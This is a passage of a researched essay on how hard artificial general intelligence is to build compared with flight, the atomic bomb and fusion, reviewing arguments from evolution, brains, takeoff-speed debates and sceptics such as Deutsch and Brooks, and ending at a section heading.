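# How hard AGI is compared with other technologies, and whether breakthroughs come easily once the principles are known

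## The question, its terms and the main answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. Nobody has built one. Researchers disagree over how its difficulty compares with that of powered flight, the atomic bomb or a fusion power plant. They also disagree over whether a working machine would follow within a few years once somebody worked out the principles, or most of the labour would still remain.

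Nuclear physics offers examples of both quick and slow progress once the principles are known. Chemists in Berlin found at the end of 1938 that uranium nuclei can split, and the United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years later, in July 1945. Engineers have worked for about seventy years on generating power from fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the Sun. Physicists already understood the reaction when that work began, but no fusion plant yet sells electricity. Since the principles were known in both cases, knowing them cannot explain why the bomb took so much less time.

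### Three questions

Arguments about AGI tend to confuse three questions. How hard is AGI to build compared with other technologies? Must its builders understand intelligence before they can make it? Does the last step come suddenly, or as one more small improvement in a long series? Answering one question need not settle the others. Researchers might search for a century and then finish AGI in a month, or they might reach it through steady work that nobody fully understood at any stage.

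*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is something like the standard text on whether building AI requires understanding intelligence. It contains blog posts, first written in late 2008, in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question. Yudkowsky compared people who want AI without a theory of intelligence to would-be aviators who know only that birds somehow fly. He wrote that such people need the concept of lift, because it shows how something can fly without being much like a bird. He listed the ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence: run neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain, wait for the Internet to grow complex enough, type in enough common-sense facts, copy a brain piece by piece from scans, or rerun evolution inside a computer. He granted that the copied brain and the artificial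 evolution would eventually work, though evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon. So even on Yudkowsky's account, understanding is not strictly necessary, but it makes building AI practical.

Hanson answered that some systems can be just "a mass of details", and that mastering such a system requires mastering the details. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had merged the question of whether compact insights about intelligence exist with the question of whether anyone is likely to find them in reasonable time. The distinction is useful because a principle can be short and still take generations to find.

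### Principle, breakthrough, existence proof

A principle explains why a kind of device works, well enough that engineers can tell designs that can work from designs that cannot. Lift is one example, and the roboticist Brooks (2020) gives another in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. Two hundred years ago nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy in chemical reactions compares with the pull of the Earth. Today we can calculate the answer. The same calculation suggests that today's chemical rockets probably could not reach orbit from a planet with twice the Earth's diameter and the same density, where gravity would be twice as strong. Knowing the principle therefore also helps engineers judge how hard their problem is, and people who don't know it are usually guessing about the difficulty.

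A breakthrough is the first working demonstration of a new capability. It comes after the idea and before the useful product, sometimes long before. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, but Brooks says the aeroplanes of 1910 were still only for daredevils. For AGI, the breakthrough would be the first machine that meets the definition, even if it were slow and used a lot of electricity.

An existence proof is a thing in nature that already does what the inventor wants. Birds were an existence proof for aviators, and brains are one for AI researchers. Brooks, who expects AGI to take far longer than most of his colleagues do, called human beings an existence proof as early as 1990, as Buteau notes in *Lessons from Rodney Brooks*. An existence proof shows that a thing is possible, but not how hard it is to build. The Sun is an existence proof for fusion, yet fusion power has still been hard to engineer.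 The physicists who built the first nuclear chain reaction had no natural example to look at.

People disagree about how hard AGI is partly because they set different bars for it. The AI alignment researcher Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, asks for a system that could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. For the physicist Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, an AGI is a program that creates new explanations and chooses its own aims. It could learn to win at chess but could also decline to play, so no list of tasks would define it. The cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set a bar that looks very low. Their imaginary engineer only has to produce an algorithm that picks humanly possible behaviour somewhat more often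 than chance, and they argue that even this is out of reach.

### What "hard" can mean

A technology can be hard to develop because it takes many years, a lot of money or many people. It can also be hard because its inventors must search through a vast number of possibilities, or because the engineering leaves little room for error. These measures rank technologies differently. The atomic bomb was developed quickly, but it took one of the largest industrial efforts of the Second World War. The Wright brothers funded their work with the earnings of their bicycle business, but others had failed for generations before them. Fusion power has been slow and expensive to develop, and its engineering tolerances are tight.

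One kind of effort also doesn't convert into another at a fixed rate. Yudkowsky's example is that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Spending more on AGI may therefore not shorten the time needed to build it proportionally.

Mathematics comes closest to a pure case of search, where all the difficulty lies in finding the answer. Byrnes gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that its proof need not be long or intricate, because many proofs that took enormous work to find look elegant afterwards. He expects AGI to be similar, which would place it among the inventions that take the most years to find but the least labour to finish. Researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars without working out how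 the human cortex learns. But once a system of the right kind does anything impressive, Byrnes guesses that it would take between zero and thirty person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He notes that the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same gap.

A design can also need less precision when a key component improves. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo argues that if engines had been a hundred times more powerful for their weight, a very crude and wasteful aircraft would have flown, and the Wrights' particular insights would have mattered much less. He adds that simply bolting such an engine onto Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have worked, but a working design would have been easier to find. He believes something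 similar holds for AI as neural networks grow.

### Neural networks and scaling

A neural network is a very large calculation built from simple connected units. Each connection has a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Engineers set these numbers by training the network rather than choosing them directly. They start with random numbers. Then they feed in an example, measure how far the output is from the one they wanted, and shift the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating these steps with an enormous number of examples. Scaling means improving an AI system by using more computation, more data and a larger network, with the method largely unchanged.

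Knowing how to train a neural network requires much less understanding than knowing how the finished network works. Neural networks are therefore directly relevant to whether people must understand something before they can build it.

### Four answers

Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect AGI to have a simple core and to arrive quickly once somebody finds it. Yudkowsky compares this to chemistry, where alchemists had to memorise many recipes and the work became much easier once scientists understood the principles. Byrnes argues that large language models, the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, lack this core and will never acquire it. He argues that a different kind of algorithm will reach superintelligence with a small fraction of the computation, but concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare among technologies with a lot of money at stake.

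Deutsch, Brooks and van Rooij's group think that AGI is unusually hard and that present methods lack what it needs, but they have little else in common. Deutsch holds that thinking has no testable target, so researchers will have to abandon the standard technique of defining an objective and training a program to meet it. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, the summary of a talk for a Cambridge audience, gives his position that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. Brooks compares current AI to the aeroplane and human-level intelligence to the Moon. Better aeroplanes will change the world but will never reach the Moon, because the trip needs rockets, which work on different principles. Van Rooij and colleagues offer a mathematical proof that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, meaning that the required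 computation outgrows any realistic computer as situations become more complex. Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof concerns arbitrary data, whereas human behaviour is highly structured.

A third view is that scale and search can substitute for knowing the principles. The computer scientist Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over seventy years of AI research, programs built on researchers' own understanding repeatedly lost to general methods that could use more computation as it became cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Kokotajlo gives a stronger version to an imaginary debater called Shorty, who holds that size and training time are the key variables. Shorty argues that once engineers can train a network as large as the human brain for as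 long as a human lifetime, the remaining details should take only a few years. Kokotajlo himself calls the precedent of birds and aeroplanes weak evidence for this.

Hanson and the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubt that there is a single last step. Hanson argues that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that AI will improve mainly by accumulating content and less through overall design. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and it will already have transformed the world by the time AGI itself arrives. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives his testable prediction that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He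 still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

Writers who agree on one question may disagree on another. Byrnes and Brooks both think current approaches will fall short of AGI, but Byrnes expects very little work to remain once the missing idea is found. Shorty's plan is close to the first item on Yudkowsky's list of ways to dodge the problem. Hanson and Sutton disagree about how an AI should get its knowledge. Hanson wrote in 2008 that getting human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture was "pure fantasy". Sutton thinks researchers should build in only the methods of learning and let the machine find the content. Large language models complicate this disagreement. They use a general learning method, as Sutton recommends, but they learn from an immense stock of human writing, and Hanson had told Yudkowsky that an AI would need some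 way to inherit large parts of what humanity already knows.

As of December 2026, the strongest AI models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. They cannot yet do virtually every cognitive task as well as people can. The models are neural networks, which their makers can train without fully understanding how they work.

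Several kinds of evidence bear on the three questions. Some arguments draw on what brains and evolution suggest about how simple intelligence could be, and others on what the theory of computation shows to be impossible. The histories of flight, fission and fusion show how particular inventions went from principle to working machine, and studies of invention in general measure how much science helped. Some researchers have counted sudden jumps across many technologies, and others have worked out base rates or polled experts. AI's own record is also evidence, and it has recently grown much longer.

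## What brains and evolution suggest about how simple AGI could be

Human brains do everything AGI would have to do, and no engineer designed them. Many people infer that engineers should be able to build AGI, and some infer that it should not take long. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued this way in 1976, citing animal flight as a precedent.

### The existence-proof argument

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a compact form in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, unpacked this into four steps:

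1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then it was not very hard to evolve.
3. If it was not very hard to evolve, then it is not extremely hard to engineer.
4. If it is not extremely hard to engineer, then engineers will probably manage it before long.

If brains are physical systems, the first step of the argument shows that a physical system can have general intelligence. Any conclusion about how hard AGI is to build also requires the other three steps. Shulman and Bostrom point out that biology alone can't justify the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do. Engineers can plan ahead and throw away a bad design, which natural selection cannot do, but evolution had billions of years and a whole planet of organisms. Someone who already trusted AI researchers to solve even problems that had defeated evolution would not need the evolutionary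 argument.

### Would we notice if intelligence were a fluke?

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not show that it was easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, simple nervous systems improve smoothly into brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with intelligent beings. In the other, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life ever does. In both cases, everyone who wonders how hard intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it evolved.

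Whether our own existence is evidence depends on an unsettled problem in philosophy. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people on heads or a thousand on tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You would certainly be in one of those rooms on heads, but would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being there on tails, so heads is a hundred times as likely. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence for hypotheses with more people in them. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so this exactly cancels the first effect and the odds return to even.

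Easy evolution would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as a fluke would, so applying the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds that evolution was easy by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if other evidence favoured a fluke by a trillion trillion to one, it would barely change the result. The existence-proof argument would then be safe, but we would have reached a major conclusion about biology with almost no biological evidence. The assumption also has consequences that many people find absurd. Anyone who gives even the slightest chance to an infinite world full of observers like us would have to become certain of it.

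Under the self-sampling assumption alone, the fact that we evolved is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. We need evidence that the selection effect could not have produced, such as traits that evolved outside our own ancestry. For example, humans could exist without echolocation, so its presence in bats is a fair sign that it evolves fairly easily.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

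Intelligence outside our own line is therefore the most useful evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses still evolved large central nervous systems, memory and tool use. The ancestors of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which split from our line about 100 million years ago, seem roughly as clever as the great apes.

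Because of the selection effect, every observer must have clever ancestors, but octopuses did not have to be clever for us to exist. Their intelligence is therefore good evidence that the path from a worm's nervous system to a crow's brain is not extremely improbable.

Other intelligent animals are incomplete evidence about how easily human-level intelligence evolves. They all inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, and as far as Shulman and Bostrom could tell, nervous systems evolved only once, so that first step may have been a fluke. Shared inheritance can also be hard to spot. Eyes evolved many times in very different forms, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Crow brains may work by methods that don't extend to human thinking, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to other subjects. No other lineage has reached human-level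 intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Shulman and Bostrom count the other hominids among the species that humans drove to extinction.

In slides on the same subject, Shulman reduces the possibilities to three. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily. There may be a hard step between animals such as crows or chimpanzees and humans. Or the wormlike ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain plan that was unusually easy to extend.

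### How many strokes of luck?

The physicist Brandon Carter drew the gloomier conclusion that evolution usually needs far longer to produce intelligence than planets stay habitable, and that Earth was very lucky. Intelligence took more than four billion years to appear here, and the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in a little over another billion. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection with the lifetime of a star, so it would be a coincidence if the two were similar. If evolution usually needed much less time, we should have appeared earlier.

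The same kind of reasoning shows that Earth's history is compatible with a few enormous strokes of luck, but not with a hundred. A step in evolution counts as hard here if it would normally take longer than the planet's whole habitable lifetime. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in sequence within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. If Earth has used 4.4 billion years of a 5.5-billion-year window, or 80 per cent, then among planets that complete every step in that window, the share that finish as early as Earth did is 0.8ⁿ. That share is 51 per cent for three hard steps, 21 per cent for seven (the figure Hanson calculated in 1998), and about two in ten billion for a hundred.

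The hard steps should also be spread across that whole history, so it is very unlikely that more than one happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

This calculation limits how many hard steps there could have been, but it cannot show how hard any one of them was. Hanson compares the problem to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour. If we hear only from people who succeeded, a lock that usually takes ten hours and one that usually takes a million years will both seem to have taken about 15 minutes.

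If evolution needed luck to produce human intelligence, that makes AGI harder only if the luck was in the design of brains. The origin of life may have been extremely improbable, but engineers have electricity and silicon and do not need to repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the existence-proof argument and that the self-sampling assumption perhaps supports it moderately. Their conclusion seems fair, though a single very hard step between apes and people would also fit all of this evidence.

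### The price of rerunning evolution

Engineers who knew nothing about intelligence could in principle repeat evolution inside a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take. They assumed that most of it would go to running simulated brains, because evolving artificial minds requires testing them.

About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, insects would have 10²⁴ between them, and Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. A very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. The most detailed models take around ten billion, and models that lump neurons together might need only one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. They put the total at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations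 per second. (The inputs they list actually multiply to about 10³⁴ at the low end, but the conclusion is the same.)

The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Computing power had recently been growing tenfold about every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would raise it only to 10³¹ FLOPS.

Engineers could skip a lot of this work. Much of evolution, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, had little to do with intelligence. Evolution also keeps repeating mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could select for intelligence directly and test each simulated creature briefly instead of simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom thought these shortcuts might reduce the work by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, but saw no way to tell which.

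Copying evolution therefore looks impractical, but the estimate applies to one very wasteful method. Developers train today's AI models rather than evolving them. Training uses each batch of examples to make a small correction to every connection in a neural network, whereas natural selection acts on little more than how many offspring an animal leaves.

### How much design fits in a genome

The genome is a more encouraging piece of evidence, because it limits how long the brain's design can be. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs. Each of them is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits in total, or 750 megabytes. This has to cover the liver, the bones and the immune system as well as the brain. Byrnes relies on this limit in *Foom & Doom 1*, where he argues that the brain's algorithm must be simple enough to fit. (The limit isn't perfectly strict,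 since a genome does nothing without a living cell to read it.)

The genome's 750 megabytes limit the brain's starting design, meaning the rules by which it grows and learns, but not what the brain later contains. An adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, more than 16,000 times the size of the genome, so the genome cannot list them individually. Growth and experience have to supply most of the detail, so an engineer who had the starting design would still need to train a system built from it. Artificial neural networks have a similar split between a short training program and the far larger set of numbers it produces.

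The limit is also looser than it sounds, because 750 megabytes of text would fill 250,000 pages at 3,000 characters a page. And even a very short design can be hard to find. A string of 300 bits takes up less than 40 bytes, but there are more possible strings of that length than atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could find a particular one by trying them all. Finding it is practical only if partial successes lead towards the answer, and we can't tell from the length of the genome whether they do.

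### Why a complicated brain need not mean a complicated AGI

People who think AGI is far off often list things that brains have and AI lacks. Brains probably learn by a different rule from the one that trains artificial networks. They have many chemical signals, and supporting cells that may take part in the computation, and they can reassign regions after an injury. Kokotajlo thinks such lists are almost no evidence about how hard AGI is. (He writes about "transformative AI", which need not match people at everything.)

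He thinks his brain would look exactly as it does even if AGI required only a simple network ten times its size, with ten times as much training. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would expose the child to predators for longer. Evolution therefore favours shortcuts and inborn instincts, even where a bigger, simpler brain would do the same job. Finding those shortcuts takes no extra resources, because natural selection already acts on millions of animals over millions of generations. Some instincts may have nothing to do with ability, since an animal whose brain was a brilliant blank slate might never try to reproduce.

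An observation should change our minds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Brains would almost certainly look complicated and mysterious whether AGI is easy or hard, so the fact that they do should barely change our estimate of how hard it is. For the same reason, optimists can't show that AGI is easy by looking at a brain.

Kokotajlo allows that an objection of this kind could be sound. If brains have some property X that AI lacks, the objector has to argue that AGI needs X and that researchers won't work out how to get X soon after their networks are large enough and train for long enough. Aeroplanes, for example, never needed a bird's energy efficiency, and inventors solved the problems of steering and balance, which aeroplanes did need.

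### A test case: learning from little data

Kokotajlo's own example of X is data efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. The weak version of the objection is that people learn from far fewer examples than AI does, so AGI must be distant. His stronger version adapts an argument by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. In this version, transformative AI would have to manage corporations, lead armies, design chips and write papers on AI theory. A slow learner would make serious mistakes in these jobs, and the world would have changed by the time it mastered them. Researchers have also tried for decades to make AI learn from less data, and larger networks improve too slowly to close the gap. Kokotajlo thought this argument had the right form, but he didn't accept it, because he had made up factual claims that sounded plausible and suspected that some were false.

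The largest language models still train on tens of trillions of word fragments, while a twelve-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words. Yet on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), it was the latest of hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems that people had solved with AI since September. At least in mathematics, original research doesn't require learning as efficiently as a human does.

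Mathematics, however, is a favourable case for AI because computers can check proofs. A model can practise on a vast number of problems, so it doesn't need to learn much from each one. The head of a company makes only a few large decisions of each kind, waits a long time for the results, and can't go back and try something else. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, considers the possibility that models will solve the toughest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

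The other half of Kokotajlo's test is whether researchers are about to find X, and the record on this is mixed. A trained model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its input, but it does not normally retain what it learned for its next task. The usual comparison with human learners is also unfair to machines, since a teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move. Data efficiency may still be necessary for AGI, which must handle nearly every kind of cognitive work, but the objection is much weaker than it was in 2021.

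### Byrnes's simple core

Kokotajlo's argument leaves open the possibility that today's kind of network only needs to be larger, but Byrnes thinks the brain is evidence of a better algorithm that nobody has found. His main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the whole cortex runs more or less one learning algorithm, which starts in a random state and learns vision, language and reasoning. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and the simulations built from them have no modern practical use.

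Byrnes also points to how much one brain design can do. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, but people invented farming, computers and rockets without any further change to the brain's design. Eight billion people now share that design. Someone learning to steer a new kind of robot by remote control gets much better within hours, without any redesign of the brain. Byrnes expects AGI to take on new jobs in the same way, without a separate research project for each one.

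Byrnes guesses that such a system could learn everything from scratch on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of that period, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². Ten data-centre chips, each running at 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform that many in a little over three weeks. Byrnes doesn't defend the figure in the essay. It depends on his opinions about which of the brain's many processes do useful computation, and other people could reasonably choose a number thousands of times higher.

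One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but he lists as exceptions wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. Suitcases and baseball bats are poor precedents for a problem on which people have already spent billions of dollars. The chain reaction is a better one, but physicists could not have produced it before they understood enough about the nucleus. Byrnes replies that a similar lack of understanding may be holding back AGI.

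Byrnes had also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis might have a short proof. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found is 17 million lines long, written in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check every step. If the lines average forty characters, that is 680 megabytes, nearly the size of the human genome. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Alpöge as saying that the argument contains far more mathematics than he had once imagined it would need. The example does not currently support Byrnes, but he may still turn out to be right about it, because Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively and formal proofs are always much longer than ordinary ones.

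The proof also counts against Byrnes's claim that language models have a natural ceiling. He argued that they get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, and that it is unclear how to take them much beyond what people already know. But Alpöge reports that he supplied the early direction and Claude then far outpaced him, so in mathematics a language model has gone beyond existing human knowledge. Two weeks after the announcement, Byrnes (2026) restated his view with only minor updates in *My AGI safety research*. He still thinks the "secret sauce" of human intelligence is a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than language models.

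### Does a short recipe mean little work?

Even if Byrnes is right that a simple core exists, his forecast of a sudden arrival also depends on little work remaining once somebody finds it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputed this in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He wrote that large language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could convey, but that it still took many years of research to reach the current models. He expects that people would first build a weak version of the brain's algorithm, combine it with language models and run it on enormous computers. He also expects that somebody would use a much larger cluster to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

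They also disagree about AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes says it needed a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it. Greenblatt estimates that this second step took 30 to 300 times as much computation. He adds that AI as a whole took many years to pass through the range of human ability in both games.

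In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, published in February 2026, Byrnes argues that the history of language models supports his view. Around 2018 developers switched to the transformer, the network design that language models still use. He estimates that other improvements to the core learning algorithm have since made training only about ten times as efficient. He attributes the remaining progress to other sources, including better data and careful tuning to particular hardware. Training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a hobbyist can now match it for $73. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning and 8 from better data. He thinks a brain-like AGI would need neither huge data sets nor huge computers, so most of the extra work on data and tuning would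 be unnecessary.

Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that the comparison is not strong evidence. It also leaves much of Greenblatt's objection unanswered. Anyone who understood the transformer in 2018 still had to wait years for a useful assistant, because data and hardware mattered as well as the algorithm. In forecasting that the last stage will take at most thirty person-years, Byrnes assumes that a machine nobody has built will need much less of both. Brains are good evidence that such a machine can exist, but they give us little reason to expect the first crude copy to work well, because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes is much less confident about when somebody will find the algorithm. In 2025 he guessed "probably 5 to 25 years" and added that nobody knows.

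## The case that AGI is harder than anything built before

Byrnes thinks that AI researchers lack one idea and that little work will remain once somebody has it. Deutsch, Brooks, and van Rooij and colleagues each see a much larger obstacle. Another, more practical worry is that engineers cannot work toward a goal nobody can define.

### Deutsch: nobody can specify creativity

Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible. He argues that a general-purpose computer can imitate any physical object, given enough time and memory. *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes him recalling that he proved this in the 1980s with the quantum theory of computation. Brains are physical objects, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does. Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015), a mostly sympathetic commentary, reaches the same conclusion with the simpler existence-proof argument.

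Deutsch asks why knowing this has not helped. In a 2012 essay on the Oxford Martin School website, he wrote that nobody was any better at programming an AGI than the computing pioneer Alan Turing would have been. Turing had predicted in 1950 that by 2000 people would talk about thinking machines without fear of contradiction. Deutsch treats even the term AGI as an excuse for the failure, because researchers needed a new name for the original goal after letting the older one, AI, spread to game-playing programs, search engines and chatbots.

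He explains the failure in *Creative blocks*, the longer version of the essay. Programmers normally begin by specifying what they want. For a payroll program, they can list the hours and rates that go in and the wages that should come out. Deutsch thinks human brains are unique because they create new explanations, and that nobody can specify this ability in the same way, because anyone who could write the new explanation into the specification would already have it. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are bold guesses that evidence can test but cannot supply. On this view, a program that extracts patterns from data would not be creating explanations, however well it worked. According to Gizmodo's *Will philosophy unlock the puzzle that is artificial intelligence?*, this means AI researchers will have to listen to philosophers.

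One reader of *Creative blocks* replied on the forum LessWrong that finding a new solution requires some kind of search, because no shortcut works on every problem. The reader added that experience with similar problems makes the search more efficient, so researchers should look for better methods of search and learning. If the reader is right, researchers don't need a separate philosophy of creativity.

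The mathematics of 2026 supports this reply. Nobody could have specified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but mathematicians could specify exactly what would count as a proof, and a computer could check it. A test for success can therefore replace a description of the answer. That removes much of Deutsch's reason for thinking that ordinary methods cannot create anything new, at least where such a test exists. His argument is stronger where there is no such test. No program can check, for example, whether a theory in physics is a good explanation. The machine also did not have to work out that the question was worth asking, because Bernhard Riemann had posed it in 1859.

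Deutsch has since accepted a test of his position. TelecomLive's *Would that be enough to convince you* describes an event in Berlin on 24 September 2025, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him about a future model called GPT-8. Altman asked whether Deutsch would be convinced if the model worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile quantum physics with Einstein's account of gravity, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that he would.

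No AI had passed this test by December 2026. The explanation matters to Deutsch because he thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, as he says in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. The explanation would also be the harder part to judge, because a language model can write a persuasive but false account of why it chose a problem. The judges would need other evidence of how the model had worked.

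### Brooks: aeroplanes do not reach the Moon

Brooks published his comparison with flight in December 2020. He likens AI research in the decades after 1956 to hot-air balloons, kites and gliders. He says deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, did for AI around 2010 what light, powerful engines had done for flight. He expects people to stay involved in using AI for many decades, as pilots have in flying. He thinks that even a hundred years of improvements to the same basic design will not produce human-level intelligence. In expert surveys about when it will arrive, his estimate of the wait is usually ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic person's.

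He adds that nobody knows how deep AI's "gravity well" is, and rocket arithmetic shows how much the depth could matter. Among planets of the same density, the speed needed to reach orbit rises in proportion to the planet's diameter, but a rocket's launch weight rises exponentially with that speed. With the best chemical fuels, and ignoring air resistance and similar losses, a rocket on Earth has to weigh about 6 times as much at launch as in orbit. The ratio would be about 36 on a planet twice as wide, and about 1,300 on one four times as wide, which is Brooks's extreme case. Someone who didn't know the equation might have guessed that the widest planet would be only four times as hard to leave as Earth.

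Brooks acknowledges that he held his belief before he found the analogy. The analogy explains his view well but adds little independent evidence for it. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas many useful things lie between today's AI and a human mind. The commenter preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People believed that the molecules of living things required a vital force until chemists learned to make them, slowly working up to more complex ones. The commenter allowed that useful intermediate systems could turn out to be parts of the eventual rocket, or could just encourage people to build longer ladders.

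The essay doesn't state a test, but it implies that Brooks would be wrong if a neural network of essentially the 2020 design reached human-level intelligence by 2120. This test is loose, because developers have since taught language models to reason at length and to use other programs. People could disagree about whether such a system is an improved version of the 2020 design or the start of a different technology.

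There are also plenty of early signs that an aeroplane will not reach space, because the air gets thinner as it climbs and both the wings and the engines lose force. If current AI had a similar ceiling well below human ability, progress should have slowed as models approached it, but no slowdown was obvious by late 2026. This is only weak evidence against Brooks's view, since he always expected the aeroplanes to get much better.

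His more recent doubts are about robots. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports his view that general-purpose humanoid robots will not enter homes soon and are not safe enough to be around people. He may well be right about that, but a machine could do virtually every cognitive task without hands.

### Attempts to prove that AGI is out of reach

Brooks and Deutsch both think that people will eventually build AGI. Others have looked for a proof that they can't, or at least not by any practical method. One long-standing attempt uses the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic that a computer could follow leaves some true statements unproved. As *Paradigms for computation* recounts, the physicist Roger Penrose inferred that mathematicians don't find truths by following a procedure they could know to be sound, and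 so must do something that computers cannot. But a machine doesn't need a procedure that is always right. It can guess, make mistakes and check its work, much as mathematicians do, and AI models have found many new proofs that way.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a broader claim, that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems that would produce it. The essay also rejects the inference, which Deutsch relies on, that computers can do whatever brains do because brains are physical and physical systems are computable. Even if that inference fails, engineers who train a neural network do not start by writing down a model of the mind. A defender of the essay could answer that the trained network is itself a mathematical model, and a poor one, but we can test how poor it is.

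Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorted arguments of this type by what they claim. Sceptics may hold that no computer could produce human-level language, that a computer would take too long to do it, or that a language model couldn't learn to do it from a feasible amount of data. They may also hold that the network has no room for the necessary mechanism, or that language isn't computation. He found that many arguments that seem to make a grander claim are really about learning. Van Rooij and colleagues make the most precise argument about learning, because they offer a proof.

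### The learning problem

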